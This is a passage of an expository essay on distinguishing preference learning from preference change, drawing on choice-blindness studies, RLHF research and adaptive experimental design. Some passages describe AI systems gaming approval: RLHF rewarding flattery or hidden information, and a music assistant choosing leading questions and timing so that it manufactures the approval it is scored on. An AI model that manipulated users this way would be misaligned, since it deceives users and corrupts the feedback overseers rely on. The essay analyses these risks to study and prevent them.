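| The person as they would have been without the system | −300 | The system cannot help people to improve on how they would have changed anyway |
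| Every version of the person that the system could bring about | No total, because the original Bob objects | Often the system may do nothing |

Using the final ratings gives a system the most freedom to manipulate, because it can gain from changing Bob even if it shows him the material only once. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models, in which people compare answers after reading them. Such training can reward a model for flattering people or hiding information from them.

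Relying on the initial ratings protects the original Bob. But if Bob starts as a believer, the system will keep him believing, and will draw him back if he ever stops. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a user with unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

This approach doesn't prevent the system from changing people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will dislike the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there. A system that serves the preferences he would have had without it will do the same, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

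Unanimous approval is the most cautious standard. A system's policy π passes only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Here θ is any cognitive state the person could reach, and EU_θ is the total reward expected from a policy, as the person would judge it in that state. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Inaction is also the only policy that passes for Diana and her AI trainer, because the tired Diana objects to the exercise.

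Since θ includes beliefs as well as tastes, unanimity also gives a veto to versions of a person who are mistaken. On Monday, our learner expects jazz to be worth 4 and would object to a month of it in place of pop, even though jazz is really worth 7 to them. A system that suspected this could instead ask the learner on Monday to approve, for example, hearing one free jazz record. A learner should welcome true information that is free, whatever it shows.

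### Approval that the intervention creates

Policymakers face a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Many nudges aim to make people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three situations. In the first, people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. In the second, people have trouble with self-control, and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or have preferences that the nudge itself produced, so their own judgement does not identify a single best nudge.

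Researchers can look for this by randomly assigning people to different nudges. Suppose they set the radios of 100 listeners to start on jazz and those of another 100 to start on pop. A month later, most people in each group say they are glad of their setting. Their approval can't show which setting suits them better. It also doesn't show that the settings changed anyone's taste, because each group may have learned only about its own channel. The researchers could have both groups listen to both channels for a few weeks and then ask again. If the groups still prefer different channels, a change in taste becomes more likely, though habit could also explain the difference.

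Some choices affect people much more deeply. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes two definitions by the philosopher L. A. Paul that closely match the distinction between learning and preference change. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise. A personally transformative one substantially changes their point of view, for instance by revising their core preferences. Becoming a parent may do both. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that people facing such a choice might be happy with either option, so their later judgement cannot settle which is better. Directly comparing how well off they would be with each option might settle it, but Paul and Sunstein acknowledge that very different lives may be hard to measure on one scale.

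The verdict can also depend on when someone gives it. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) argues that a preference someone has adapted to their circumstances can be bad for them when judged from one time in their life and unobjectionable when judged from another. If an experience transforms a person, what they now want may be better for them than what they wanted before.

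### What approval can show

Some philosophers accept that people's preferences adapt to what they can get, as in Elster's story of the fox, and use the person's own appraisal to decide which preferences are worth following. Suppose our listener stopped wanting pop because the channel closed. On this view, if they think about how this happened and still stand by their preference for jazz, they have good reason to follow it, even if their approval doesn't show that they learned anything.

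It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can endorse inconsistent preferences even after thinking about them, but no one could meet a standard that required full information about every alternative. Critics also object that a talented person who aims very low to avoid frustration may be wasting their life, even if they are content with it.

People can't reflect on an influence they don't know about. The philosopher Ben Colburn holds that preferences formed through covert influence are defective. Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with them. Even if Bruckner is right, a listener may object to how an assistant influenced them but keep the resulting taste.

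People can therefore approve or disapprove of a change whether they learned or their tastes changed:

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The listener is glad to have discovered that they enjoy jazz | The listener enjoys jazz, but objects that the assistant read their private messages to find this out |
| Taste changed | Diana is glad that the trainer got her to exercise | Derek dislikes the life of a poet that he once wanted |

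Approval is therefore more direct evidence about whether a change is acceptable than about whether it was learning. It is stronger evidence if the person agreed to the influence in advance, and if they still approve once they know exactly how it worked. Alice never agreed to let her assistant soothe her worries, and she might withdraw her approval if she found out why it did so. But advance agreement alone is not a reliable test, because Diana would have refused the trainer's nudges and Derek would have welcomed a push into poetry.

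## When the probe itself changes the person

A listener who spends ten minutes telling a researcher why they are glad they switched to jazz may like jazz more by the end of the interview. Researchers call this reactivity, meaning that asking about or testing something changes it. It is a serious problem when separating preference learning from preference change, because a probe can create the change it is meant to detect. Answering a question can make an attitude firmer, choosing an option can make people like it more, and explaining a choice can produce reasons that people then adopt.

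### Answering and choosing

Asking people about something makes them think about it, which can strengthen their attitude to it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by Clarkson, Tormala and Leone in which people thought about an object for up to one minute or up to five. Those with more time became more confident and more extreme in their attitude to it. A long interview could therefore turn a listener's slight preference for jazz into a strong one, even if they heard no music.

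Choosing an option also seems to raise people's opinion of it, but this is hard to demonstrate. In the standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The ratings of those two items usually move apart. As Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) explain in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Chen and Risen showed that this can happen even if the choice has no effect. Ratings are noisy, so people may not equally like two items that they rated equally. They tend to choose the one they really prefer, and their second ratings tend to reflect the same preference. When Chen and Risen had people rate everything twice before choosing, the ratings moved apart just as much.

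Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two holiday destinations that had supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had really shown nonsense symbols, so the choice couldn't reveal a preference. People still gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had chosen. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports the same effect for faces.

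A choice can also affect opinions about things that were not part of it. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, had people choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether they liked cats or dogs. When their chosen candidate later revealed a view on a subject such as abortion, people became more likely to agree with it. They may have wanted their opinions to fit their choice, as Hornsby and Love propose, or they may have come to trust the candidate's judgement.

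### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The strongest evidence that explanations can change preferences comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something they did not choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to introduce the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

In the 2013 version, an experimenter held up photographs of two women for four seconds, then laid them face down. The participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and slid the participant the copy of the face they had not chosen. The participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen it.

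Forty participants each experienced three swaps. They noticed 11% immediately and another 9% when they saw the original face again while rating the pair. In the debriefing, they claimed to have noticed something strange about another 13%. Even counting these, they missed about two thirds of the swaps.

Some people gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) report in *Preference Change through Choice* that one person said they had liked the earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) secretly switched the jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had picked. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

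The participants in the 2013 experiment later chose between the same faces again, with no swaps. Many picked the face they had originally rejected.

| What happened after the first choice | Share who chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| They received the face they had chosen | 93% |
| They received the other face | 57% |
| They received the other face and noticed | 83% |
| They received the other face and did not notice | 44% |

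The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because people who missed a swap may already have had weaker preferences. Participants also spent longer looking at the swapped face, which could have made them like it more. To test this, the researchers showed another group the rejected face for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. This group chose the face they had originally chosen 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap in a matching experiment.

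Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect on political attitudes. In two experiments, 372 people in Sweden rated policies on a 100-point scale and then reviewed four of their answers on a tablet. The software had moved two of them to the other side of the scale. One group only read the answers out and stated their position, while the other also explained it. People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own.

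In the first experiment, people rated the policies again after a few minutes and after a week. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 73% were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer after a few minutes, and 41% were after a week. For unaltered answers, only 11% and 12% had crossed the midpoint, which gives a baseline for retest noise. Across both experiments, attitudes on the accepted answers had moved about 20 points after a few minutes if people had only stated their position, and about 30 if they had explained it. After a week, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

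Explaining therefore seems to strengthen the effect. But the people who explained also corrected more of the altered answers, so the explainers who accepted them may have been easier to influence. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, the two groups did not clearly differ.

There are also limits to what a swap can change. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered Swedish voters' answers to a survey before an election, and the voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried a similar method online in Argentina with 3,106 people who completed the experiment. Participants let 55% of the altered answers stand, then read that their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Only 5% changed how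 they intended to vote, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even when later choices shift, tastes may not have changed. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people infer what they like from what they think they chose, which would be learning from false evidence. Researchers could withdraw that evidence by revealing the swap, then see whether people return to their first choice.

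### Repeated choices and later approval

These results weaken the evidence from repeated choices. Suppose our listener still prefers pop but presses the jazz button by mistake on Wednesday. If a researcher asks why, the listener may come up with reasons for choosing jazz and choose it again on Friday. In that case, the Friday choice was meant to reveal the mistake, but answering the question has given the listener a preference for jazz. Researchers should therefore have people repeat the choice before asking them to explain it.

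Approval is even easier to influence, because researchers usually obtain it by asking people to explain themselves. A detailed, confident explanation is weak evidence that the person had that reason when they chose. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones. A listener's account of why they switched to jazz therefore can't establish that they learned something, although the finding doesn't show that people invent their reasons for real choices.

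Memory can change as well. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people gave a different answer on a later memory questionnaire for 70% of the statements where they had missed a swap, compared with 19% of unaltered statements. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people also confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through the wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences. So a listener who disowns Monday's choice may be mistaken too. Researchers should show people an accurate record of what they chose, and give more weight to approval of choices that people felt strongly about at the time. In the political experiments, people were more likely to correct altered answers if their original view was strong and confident.

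### Moving the answers while the goal stays fixed

A probe can also change what people answer without changing what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's comparisons of examples of behaviour. From these comparisons, an algorithm infers a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how people turn their goals into comparisons, and if that assumption is wrong, it may infer the wrong goal.

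The researchers taught participants a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. One path makes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a score of −1. The other makes three moves towards it, for a score of −3. The first path has the higher partial return, the researchers' term for the score so far. But the vehicle can finish with at most 36 points after the first path, compared with 40 after the second. The first path therefore has a regret of 4, the number of points it loses compared with the best possible play.

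The researchers tried three ways to make people judge paths by one standard or the other, and compared each group's answers with a control group's.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Train people to calculate and use one of them | 10 | Clear | Clear |
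| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Too small to distinguish from chance |

The control group in the rewording experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, another wording, meant to favour a third standard, significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. Training people in one game also shifted their answers in another towards partial return but not regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate.

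All participants in a given game learned the same scoring rules, so the differences came from how they applied the rules. Showing people the regret of each path gave them information they would otherwise have had to work out, so part of that effect could come from learning about the options. Rewording gave them no new facts about the paths, but it arguably changed the question. The training and rewording groups were very small, although each person made many comparisons.

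A repeated probe should use the same wording each time. If an assistant asks our listener in March which evening they preferred, and in April which evening was the better choice, the answers may differ even if the listener has learned nothing and their taste hasn't changed.

People may not notice when their answers are changed afterwards either. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, as they would in RLHF. Sometimes the next page displayed the rejected response as their choice, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

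### Measuring the effect of the first test

Researchers can measure reactivity with the Solomon four-group design. Suppose they want to know how a free month of jazz affects how much people value jazz. They randomly divide listeners into four groups and ask only two of the groups for a valuation at the start. One of these two groups gets the free month, and so does one of the other two. Everyone gives a valuation at the end.

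| Group | Valuation at the start | Free month | Average valuation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, average 4.0 | Yes | 6.5 |
| 2 | Yes, average 4.0 | No | 4.5 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 5.5 |
| 4 | No | No | 4.0 |

The value of jazz rose by 2.5 in the first group. The other groups show where this increase came from:

Effect of the first question alone = 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5

Effect of the free month alone = 5.5 − 4.0 = 1.5

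Extra effect of having both = (6.5 − 4.5) − (5.5 − 4.0) = 0.5

The extra effect could arise because people who have just put a value on jazz listen to it more attentively. An experiment with only the first two groups would give an estimate of 2.0 for the effect of the month, which is too high for listeners who never answered the first question. With the full design, researchers need about twice as many people per group to estimate the extra effect as precisely as a simple difference between two groups.

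Researchers who only want the effect of the free month can use the third and fourth groups and question each person once, at the end. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the difference between their final answers estimates the effect. But researchers then can't see which individuals changed or subtract each person's earlier valuation. Asking the final question can still influence the answer.

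Delayed follow-ups can help here, as they can with information treatments. In Taya, Gupta and colleagues' *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), people chose between faces and later rated them. They rated the chosen face above the rejected one by 0.91 of a standard deviation if they had explained their real choice, 0.68 if they had chosen without explaining, and 0.38 if they had explained a swapped choice. About two weeks later, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.58, 0.54 and 0.55 respectively, though only 25 people took part in the follow-up. But the political shifts that Strandberg and colleagues found lasted at least a week, and Sharot and colleagues found that some effects of blind choices remained after up to three years.

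Researchers can avoid changing the person they want to understand by probing similar people instead. For example, they could try an interview on volunteers with similar listening histories, measure how far it shifts their valuations, and use it on our listener only if the shift is small. This moves the risk to the volunteers, who should agree to it. Probing volunteers also can't reveal a taste that only our listener has.

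### An assistant that chooses the questions

These remedies assume that the researcher wants an accurate answer, but an AI assistant may also gain from a particular answer. Suppose a music assistant earns a higher score when our listener says they are glad it introduced them to jazz. It could ask what they enjoyed about last night's jazz, let them list some reasons, and then ask whether they are glad they switched. Each question is honest, but together they may produce the approval that the assistant then reports.

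The assistant can also gain from choosing when to ask. Suppose the listener is unsure about jazz and says they are glad of the switch on 30% of evenings. If the assistant asks on up to five evenings and stops at the first favourable answer, its chance of getting one is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

if the answers are independent. No one has to intend this. If developers reward an assistant for approval, training will favour whatever questions produce it, whether or not they reveal anything about the listener. The persuasion experiments described earlier give reason to think that such an assistant could be effective.

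Developers can reduce the conflict of interest by having someone with no stake in the answers write the questions and set the schedule in advance. The assistant should record every answer, not just the last, and its score should not depend on answers to questions it chose. Developers could also ask a random group of users no questions and compare their later choices with everyone else's, to see whether the questions change what people choose.

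Consent makes it more acceptable to probe someone, and disclosure lets them refuse or discount a leading question, but neither makes the answers accurate. In Wu's experiment, even people who later described the swap had missed most of the swaps. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, 7 of the 12 people who noticed a swap when it happened failed to report at least one later swap. So telling our listener that questions can influence them may not protect them from that influence.

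Full disclosure can also spoil a probe. A swap works only if people don't expect it, and a listener who knows which answer helps the assistant may give that answer to be kind, or withhold it out of suspicion. Researchers can explain a concealed manipulation afterwards, as Strandberg and colleagues did, but their participants had already spent a week with attitudes that the experiment had shifted. Such concealment is harder to justify for an assistant that people rely on every day. The assistant can tell listeners beforehand that it will ask about their tastes, who benefits from the answers and how it will use them, then let them see and correct the record. But this check may miss a preference that the assistant helped to create, because the listener may now agree with what the record says.

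## Choosing the most informative probe

Every probe takes someone's time and may change the person it is meant to measure, so researchers and AI assistants can't run them all. Choosing among them is a problem of experimental design. Before running a probe, we can work out which responses preference learning and preference change each predict, and how much the result is likely to help us distinguish them.

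### Scoring a probe before running it

Suppose a listener switched from pop to jazz soon after the jazz channel published a new programme. An assistant is testing whether the listener learned something from the programme or changed their taste, and it initially treats the two explanations as equally likely. It can supply information by showing the programme to a similar listener who still chooses pop, or repeat the choice by offering the first listener the same two channels again. The table gives invented rates at which each probe shifts the choice.

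| Probe | Shift if the listener learned | Shift if their taste changed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply information: the similar listener switches to jazz | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.19 bits |
| Repeat the choice: the first listener goes back to pop | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 bits |

If the programme taught the first listener something, the similar listener should usually switch too. If it didn't, a few such listeners will still switch for their own reasons. When the choice is repeated, a listener who learned something has little reason to switch back, but one whose taste changed may switch again.

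The last column shows how much, on average, the answer will reduce uncertainty about which explanation is true. Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between the explanation and the response:

Gain(d) = Σₘ Σᵧ p(m) p(y | m, d) log₂ [ p(m | y, d) / p(m) ]

Here d is the probe, m is the explanation and y is the response. p(m) is the probability of an explanation before the probe, and p(m | y, d) is its probability afterwards. With two equally likely explanations, a probe that always revealed the right one would provide 1 bit of information.

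For a yes-or-no response, there is an easier way to get the same number. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable a response is if its probability is p. The gain is how unpredictable the response is now, minus how unpredictable it would be on average if we knew the explanation. The information probe has an overall chance of ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.45 of shifting the choice, and the repeat has a chance of 0.2, so

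Supply information: H(0.45) − ½ [H(0.7) + H(0.2)] = 0.993 − 0.802 = 0.19

Repeat the choice: H(0.2) − ½ [H(0.1) + H(0.3)] = 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.05

The assistant should therefore supply information first. If the similar listener switches, the probability of learning rises from 0.5 to 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78. If they don't, it falls to 0.15 / 0.55 = 0.27. These average to 0.5 when weighted by how likely each response is. The martingale property applies to the assistant too, so it can't expect a probe to raise the probability of learning on average.

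The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Write each explanation as a model that predicts responses.
2. Work out how likely each response to each probe is under each model.
3. Calculate the expected gain of every probe.
4. Run the probe with the highest gain.
5. Use the response to update the probability of each explanation.
6. Repeat with the new probabilities.

Suppose the similar listener switched, so learning now has a probability of 0.78. Less uncertainty remains, so the gains fall to 0.13 bits for showing the programme to another similar listener and 0.04 bits for repeating the choice. The probability of learning rises to 0.92 if that other listener also switches and drops to 0.57 if not. This calculation treats the two listeners' responses as independent once we know the explanation. If the listeners were friends who copied each other, the second response would add much less information.

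### Unknown tastes and noisy answers

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows how often each explanation leads to a shift. In practice, the rate also depends on tastes that the assistant doesn't know. To tell explanations apart, it has to average over them:

p(y | m, d) = ∫ p(y | θ, m, d) p(θ | m) dθ

where θ stands for the person's tastes and p(θ | m) is how likely those tastes are under explanation m. The gain then counts only what the assistant finds out about m. If it wanted to estimate tastes instead, it would use the same formula for gain with θ in place of m, and it might choose a very different probe.

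For example, suppose the listener now values jazz at either 6 or 8, with equal chance under both explanations. The assistant offers them a choice between jazz and a concert that it knows is worth 7 to them. If the listener makes no mistakes, their choice reveals which value is right, which provides 1 bit of information about their taste. But they have a 50% chance of choosing jazz under either explanation, so their choice provides no information about the cause of the switch. Many tests are designed to measure tastes in this way. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* applies adaptive testing to how much people discount a reward for being delayed. Such a test can measure someone's current patience precisely without showing why it has changed since last month.

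A question about taste can still help indirectly. Suppose the 0.7 in our example is an average over two equally common kinds of listener. If learning is the right explanation, the programme would move 95% of those who love big bands and 45% of those who merely like them. If change is right, it would move 20% of each. An assistant that first asked which kind a listener was would then gain 0.48 bits from showing the programme to someone who loves big bands and 0.05 bits from showing it to someone who merely likes them. The average is 0.27 bits, compared with 0.19 if it doesn't ask. A method that plans only one probe ahead would miss this benefit because it would give the question about big bands a score of zero.

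Noise reduces the gain of every probe. If one answer in ten is a mistake, the rates of 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.66 and 0.26, and the gain falls from 0.19 bits to 0.12. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* points out that with enough noise, no choice of probe helps much. When noise is low enough for the choice to matter, calculation often beats intuition. The same paper cites Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts in economics and behavioural science to set two features of an economic game so that competing models would make very different predictions. The experts' design cost more and was less informative than one chosen by computer.

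### Adaptive experiments on people

Psychologists already compare theories of the mind using adaptive design optimisation, which Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues described in 2010. A computer scores the possible questions, selects the best one, uses the answer to update the probability of each theory, and then scores the questions again.

Forgetting is a standard example. One model gives the chance of remembering an item after x seconds as a(x + 1)⁻ᵇ, and another gives it as ae⁻ᵇˣ. If a is 1 in both, and b is 0.5 in the first and 0.23 in the second, both models predict 50% recall after 3 seconds, so testing people at that delay would not distinguish them. After 15 seconds, the first model predicts 25% and the second 3%, so a test then is much more informative.

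Adaptive design can go wrong when its starting assumptions are wrong. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, ran 1,600 simulated experiments with these two models to compare adaptive design with a fixed schedule of ten delays. Adaptive design found the right model faster when the assumed spread of a and b matched the simulated people. When it didn't match, both methods at first favoured the wrong model, and adaptive design made the error worse. In separate simulations that only estimated a and b within a known model, adaptive design did better than the fixed schedule even with wrong starting assumptions.

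The same thing could happen with our listener. Suppose the assistant thinks that, if learning is the right explanation, the programme makes 90% of similar listeners switch, when the real figure is 40%. It expects to gain 0.40 bits from the probe, so it keeps using it. Each listener who switches multiplies the odds of learning by 4.5, but each one who doesn't divides them by 8. If our listener's switch did come from learning, about four of every ten similar listeners will switch. After ten such listeners, the assistant will be more than 99% sure that our listener's taste changed. A high expected gain means that the assistant expects to change its mind a lot, and it may do so in the wrong direction.

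One remedy is to use the first probes to estimate tastes. In an experiment on how people value delayed rewards, Cavagnaro and colleagues used the first three quarters of the questions to estimate each person's parameters and the rest to try to tell the models apart. The experiment took 80 questions per person, which is too many for a music assistant. Sloman and colleagues also suggest simulating people who differ from the starting assumptions, to check whether the procedure would still find the right model. They tested a score that combines information about models and parameters, but it was not consistently more reliable. *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds* (2021) notes that few researchers have designed experiments to estimate parameters and tell models apart at the same time when the models can only be simulated.

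A realistic model of a person may be too complicated for anyone to write down the probability of each response, so simulation is often the only option. In *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) generate artificial responses from each model and use them to train a neural network to estimate a design's information gain. A search program then looks for the design with the highest estimate.

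In one study, players chose repeatedly between three options, each of which paid out with a fixed probability. A computer set those probabilities to help identify which of three models best described how each player balanced trying new options against sticking with good ones. It chose extreme probabilities, where researchers usually choose middling ones. In one block of 30 choices, two options always paid and the third never did. A player who has found both winning options can't earn more by switching between them, so this design reveals a liking for variety or repetition that random payouts would hide.

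Valentin and colleagues then ran the game online with 326 people. The computer's designs left less uncertainty about which model fitted each person than the usual designs did. But a model in which people tend to repeat or avoid their last choice fitted 45% of players best under the computer's designs, compared with 14% under the usual ones. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may play differently when payouts are reliable. An informative probe can therefore show clearly how someone behaves during the probe, but they may behave differently the rest of the time.

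Neither line of work was designed to detect changing preferences. Sloman and colleagues assume that a person's parameters stay the same throughout the experiment. The players in the game learn which options give rewards, but the models don't allow them to change strategy from one block to the next. Researchers can use the same methods to compare learning with preference change if one of their models allows preferences to change.

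### Choosing the situation in which to watch someone

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers someone's reward function from what they do. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can rule out many more of them by choosing the environments in which the person acts. If the observer can freely vary how actions lead to outcomes, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward function as fully as behaviour allows. Kleine Buening and colleagues later developed ways to choose each new environment based on what the person did in earlier ones.

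A music assistant could do this by making jazz slightly harder to reach. If the listener still picks jazz when it takes three extra taps, they must prefer it to pop by enough to make up for the extra taps. But both methods assume that the reward function is fixed and that the person already acts on it fairly competently. If the listener makes the extra taps in March but not in April, neither method can represent a change in taste between the two months.

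Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, keep the person's reward fixed but let the person learn. They use mutual information to measure how much behaviour reveals about the reward. In their simplest example, someone picks action A or B and receives an apple or a banana. If each action is equally likely to produce either fruit, an expert who knows this has no reason to prefer A or B, so their choices reveal nothing about their taste. A novice who picks A and gets an apple will tend to pick A again if they like apples and try B if they don't, so whether they switch is evidence of their taste, though no single choice is.

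This works only if the observer knows that the person is learning. Giles and Chan simulated people moving around a small grid with two rewards and 25 possible combinations of values, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 attempts, an observer who mistook the learner for an expert gave the true combination a probability only slightly above 4%. In many cases, an observer with even a roughly correct model of how the person learned gave it 20% or more. Observers made the largest errors in the early attempts, when the learner's behaviour differed most from an expert's, so an assistant is most likely to misread someone who is new to the options.

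### Asking questions of someone who is changing

Active learning applies the same idea to questions. An algorithm picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the person's preferences, given their answers so far. The method depends heavily on early answers, which is a problem if the person's preferences then change. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this in simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024).

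Their motivating case is a survey about who should receive a donated kidney. Each question describes two patients by features such as age and number of dependants. In a study by Boerstler and colleagues, people answered 60 of these questions a day for ten days. Many weighted the features quite differently from one day to the next. Six questions came up repeatedly, and on some of them people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time.

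Keswani and colleagues used simulated people to compare two kinds of active learning with picking questions at random. Each simulated person scored patients by adding up weighted features, and changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some dropped all features except the most important, some started with one feature and added the rest, and some switched to entirely new weights.

Before the change, active learning was always more accurate than asking random questions. When preferences depended on five features, the better of the two active methods usually recovered after the change. Even after a switch to entirely new weights, it overtook random questions within 20 more questions on average. With ten features and a large or late change, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 questions. They were still choosing questions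 based on answers that no longer described the person.

The better active method kept its advantage when people had fixed weights and the noise came from mistakes in comparing similar patients. It lost nearly all of that advantage when the weights themselves varied from question to question, unless the variation was small.

These simulated people changed what they valued, but people in a real survey may only be working out what they think. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that people in unfamiliar situations develop their preferences as they make decisions, which makes their early answers unstable. If someone was still learning, the algorithm should give their early answers less weight but can keep relying on the later ones. If their values changed, the early answers may have been right at the time, and the later ones may also go out of date.

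### Assistants that follow a moving preference

Work on AI assistants in 2026 divides in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a person who is learning about a fixed reward. Under that assumption, a predictor that always guesses the person's last choice loses, in total, at most one round's worth more than the person does. The guarantee requires a single option to be best throughout, so it has little bearing on a person whose tastes change. The predictor also only observes choices, without running any probes.

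Other work allows the preference to change without explaining why it does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. In each round, the person knows their current preference, which can be different every time, and acts on it. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. The paper gives efficient methods for the two to learn to work together, with their average reward approaching at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

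The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is settled before the first round. If preferences can respond to what the assistant does, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals to convey them, and both players earn 1 point when the assistant guesses the preference correctly. With hindsight, some fixed code would have succeeded in at least two thirds of rounds. An opponent who sees the history and chooses the next preference can hold the players to a success rate of one half, so they fall short by at least one sixth of a point per round however long they play. Real preferences aren't chosen to make the players fail, but the guarantee still doesn't cover a listener whose taste for jazz grows because the assistant plays it.

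*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps written notes on each user. It asks a question when an instruction is unclear and its notes don't help, and it revises the notes when the user corrects it. In the paper's example, Kate asks for a drink and says she prefers Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants tea, so she corrects the assistant when it brings Coke. On the third day it brings tea, and she says she now wants coffee.

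Liang and colleagues prove that an assistant needs both kinds of feedback: answers to questions it asks before acting, and corrections afterward. An assistant that never learns from corrections keeps making mistakes at a steady rate after a preference changes, because its notes seem to contain the answer already and so it doesn't ask. An assistant that updates after each correction makes about one mistake per change. If instructions are often unclear, it also needs to ask before acting.

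*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that detects changes in a user's preferences without asking about them. The system predicts how much the user will like each response. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the system raises its uncertainty about the features involved and tries more alternatives. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones probably still wants accurate ones, so the system keeps its estimate of how much they value accuracy. It was tested on 1,500 people's ratings of 21 language models, with simulated changes of preference. When the changes were moderate, it scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating.

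| Work | What can change | Does it ask why? |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh; Kleine Buening and colleagues | Nothing about the person | No |
| Giles and Chan; Abdel Sadek and colleagues | What the person knows | No, they assume learning |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | The preference, on a schedule settled in advance | No |
| Liang and colleagues; Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | The preference, at any time | No |

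For many tasks, an assistant doesn't need to find out whether someone discovered a preference or changed it. To bring Kate the right drink, it only has to know that she wants coffee today, not whether she discovered that she likes coffee or stopped liking tea. The cause matters more when the assistant may have influenced her preference, or when it has to decide whether an instruction she gave last month still stands. In those cases, it could respond to a correction or a failed prediction by running a probe as well as updating its notes.

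### When a probe is worth its cost

A probe is worth running only if its answer could change what the assistant does. Its value to the person is

Value(d) = Σᵧ p(y | d) × (value of the best action after y) − (value of the best action now) − cost(d)

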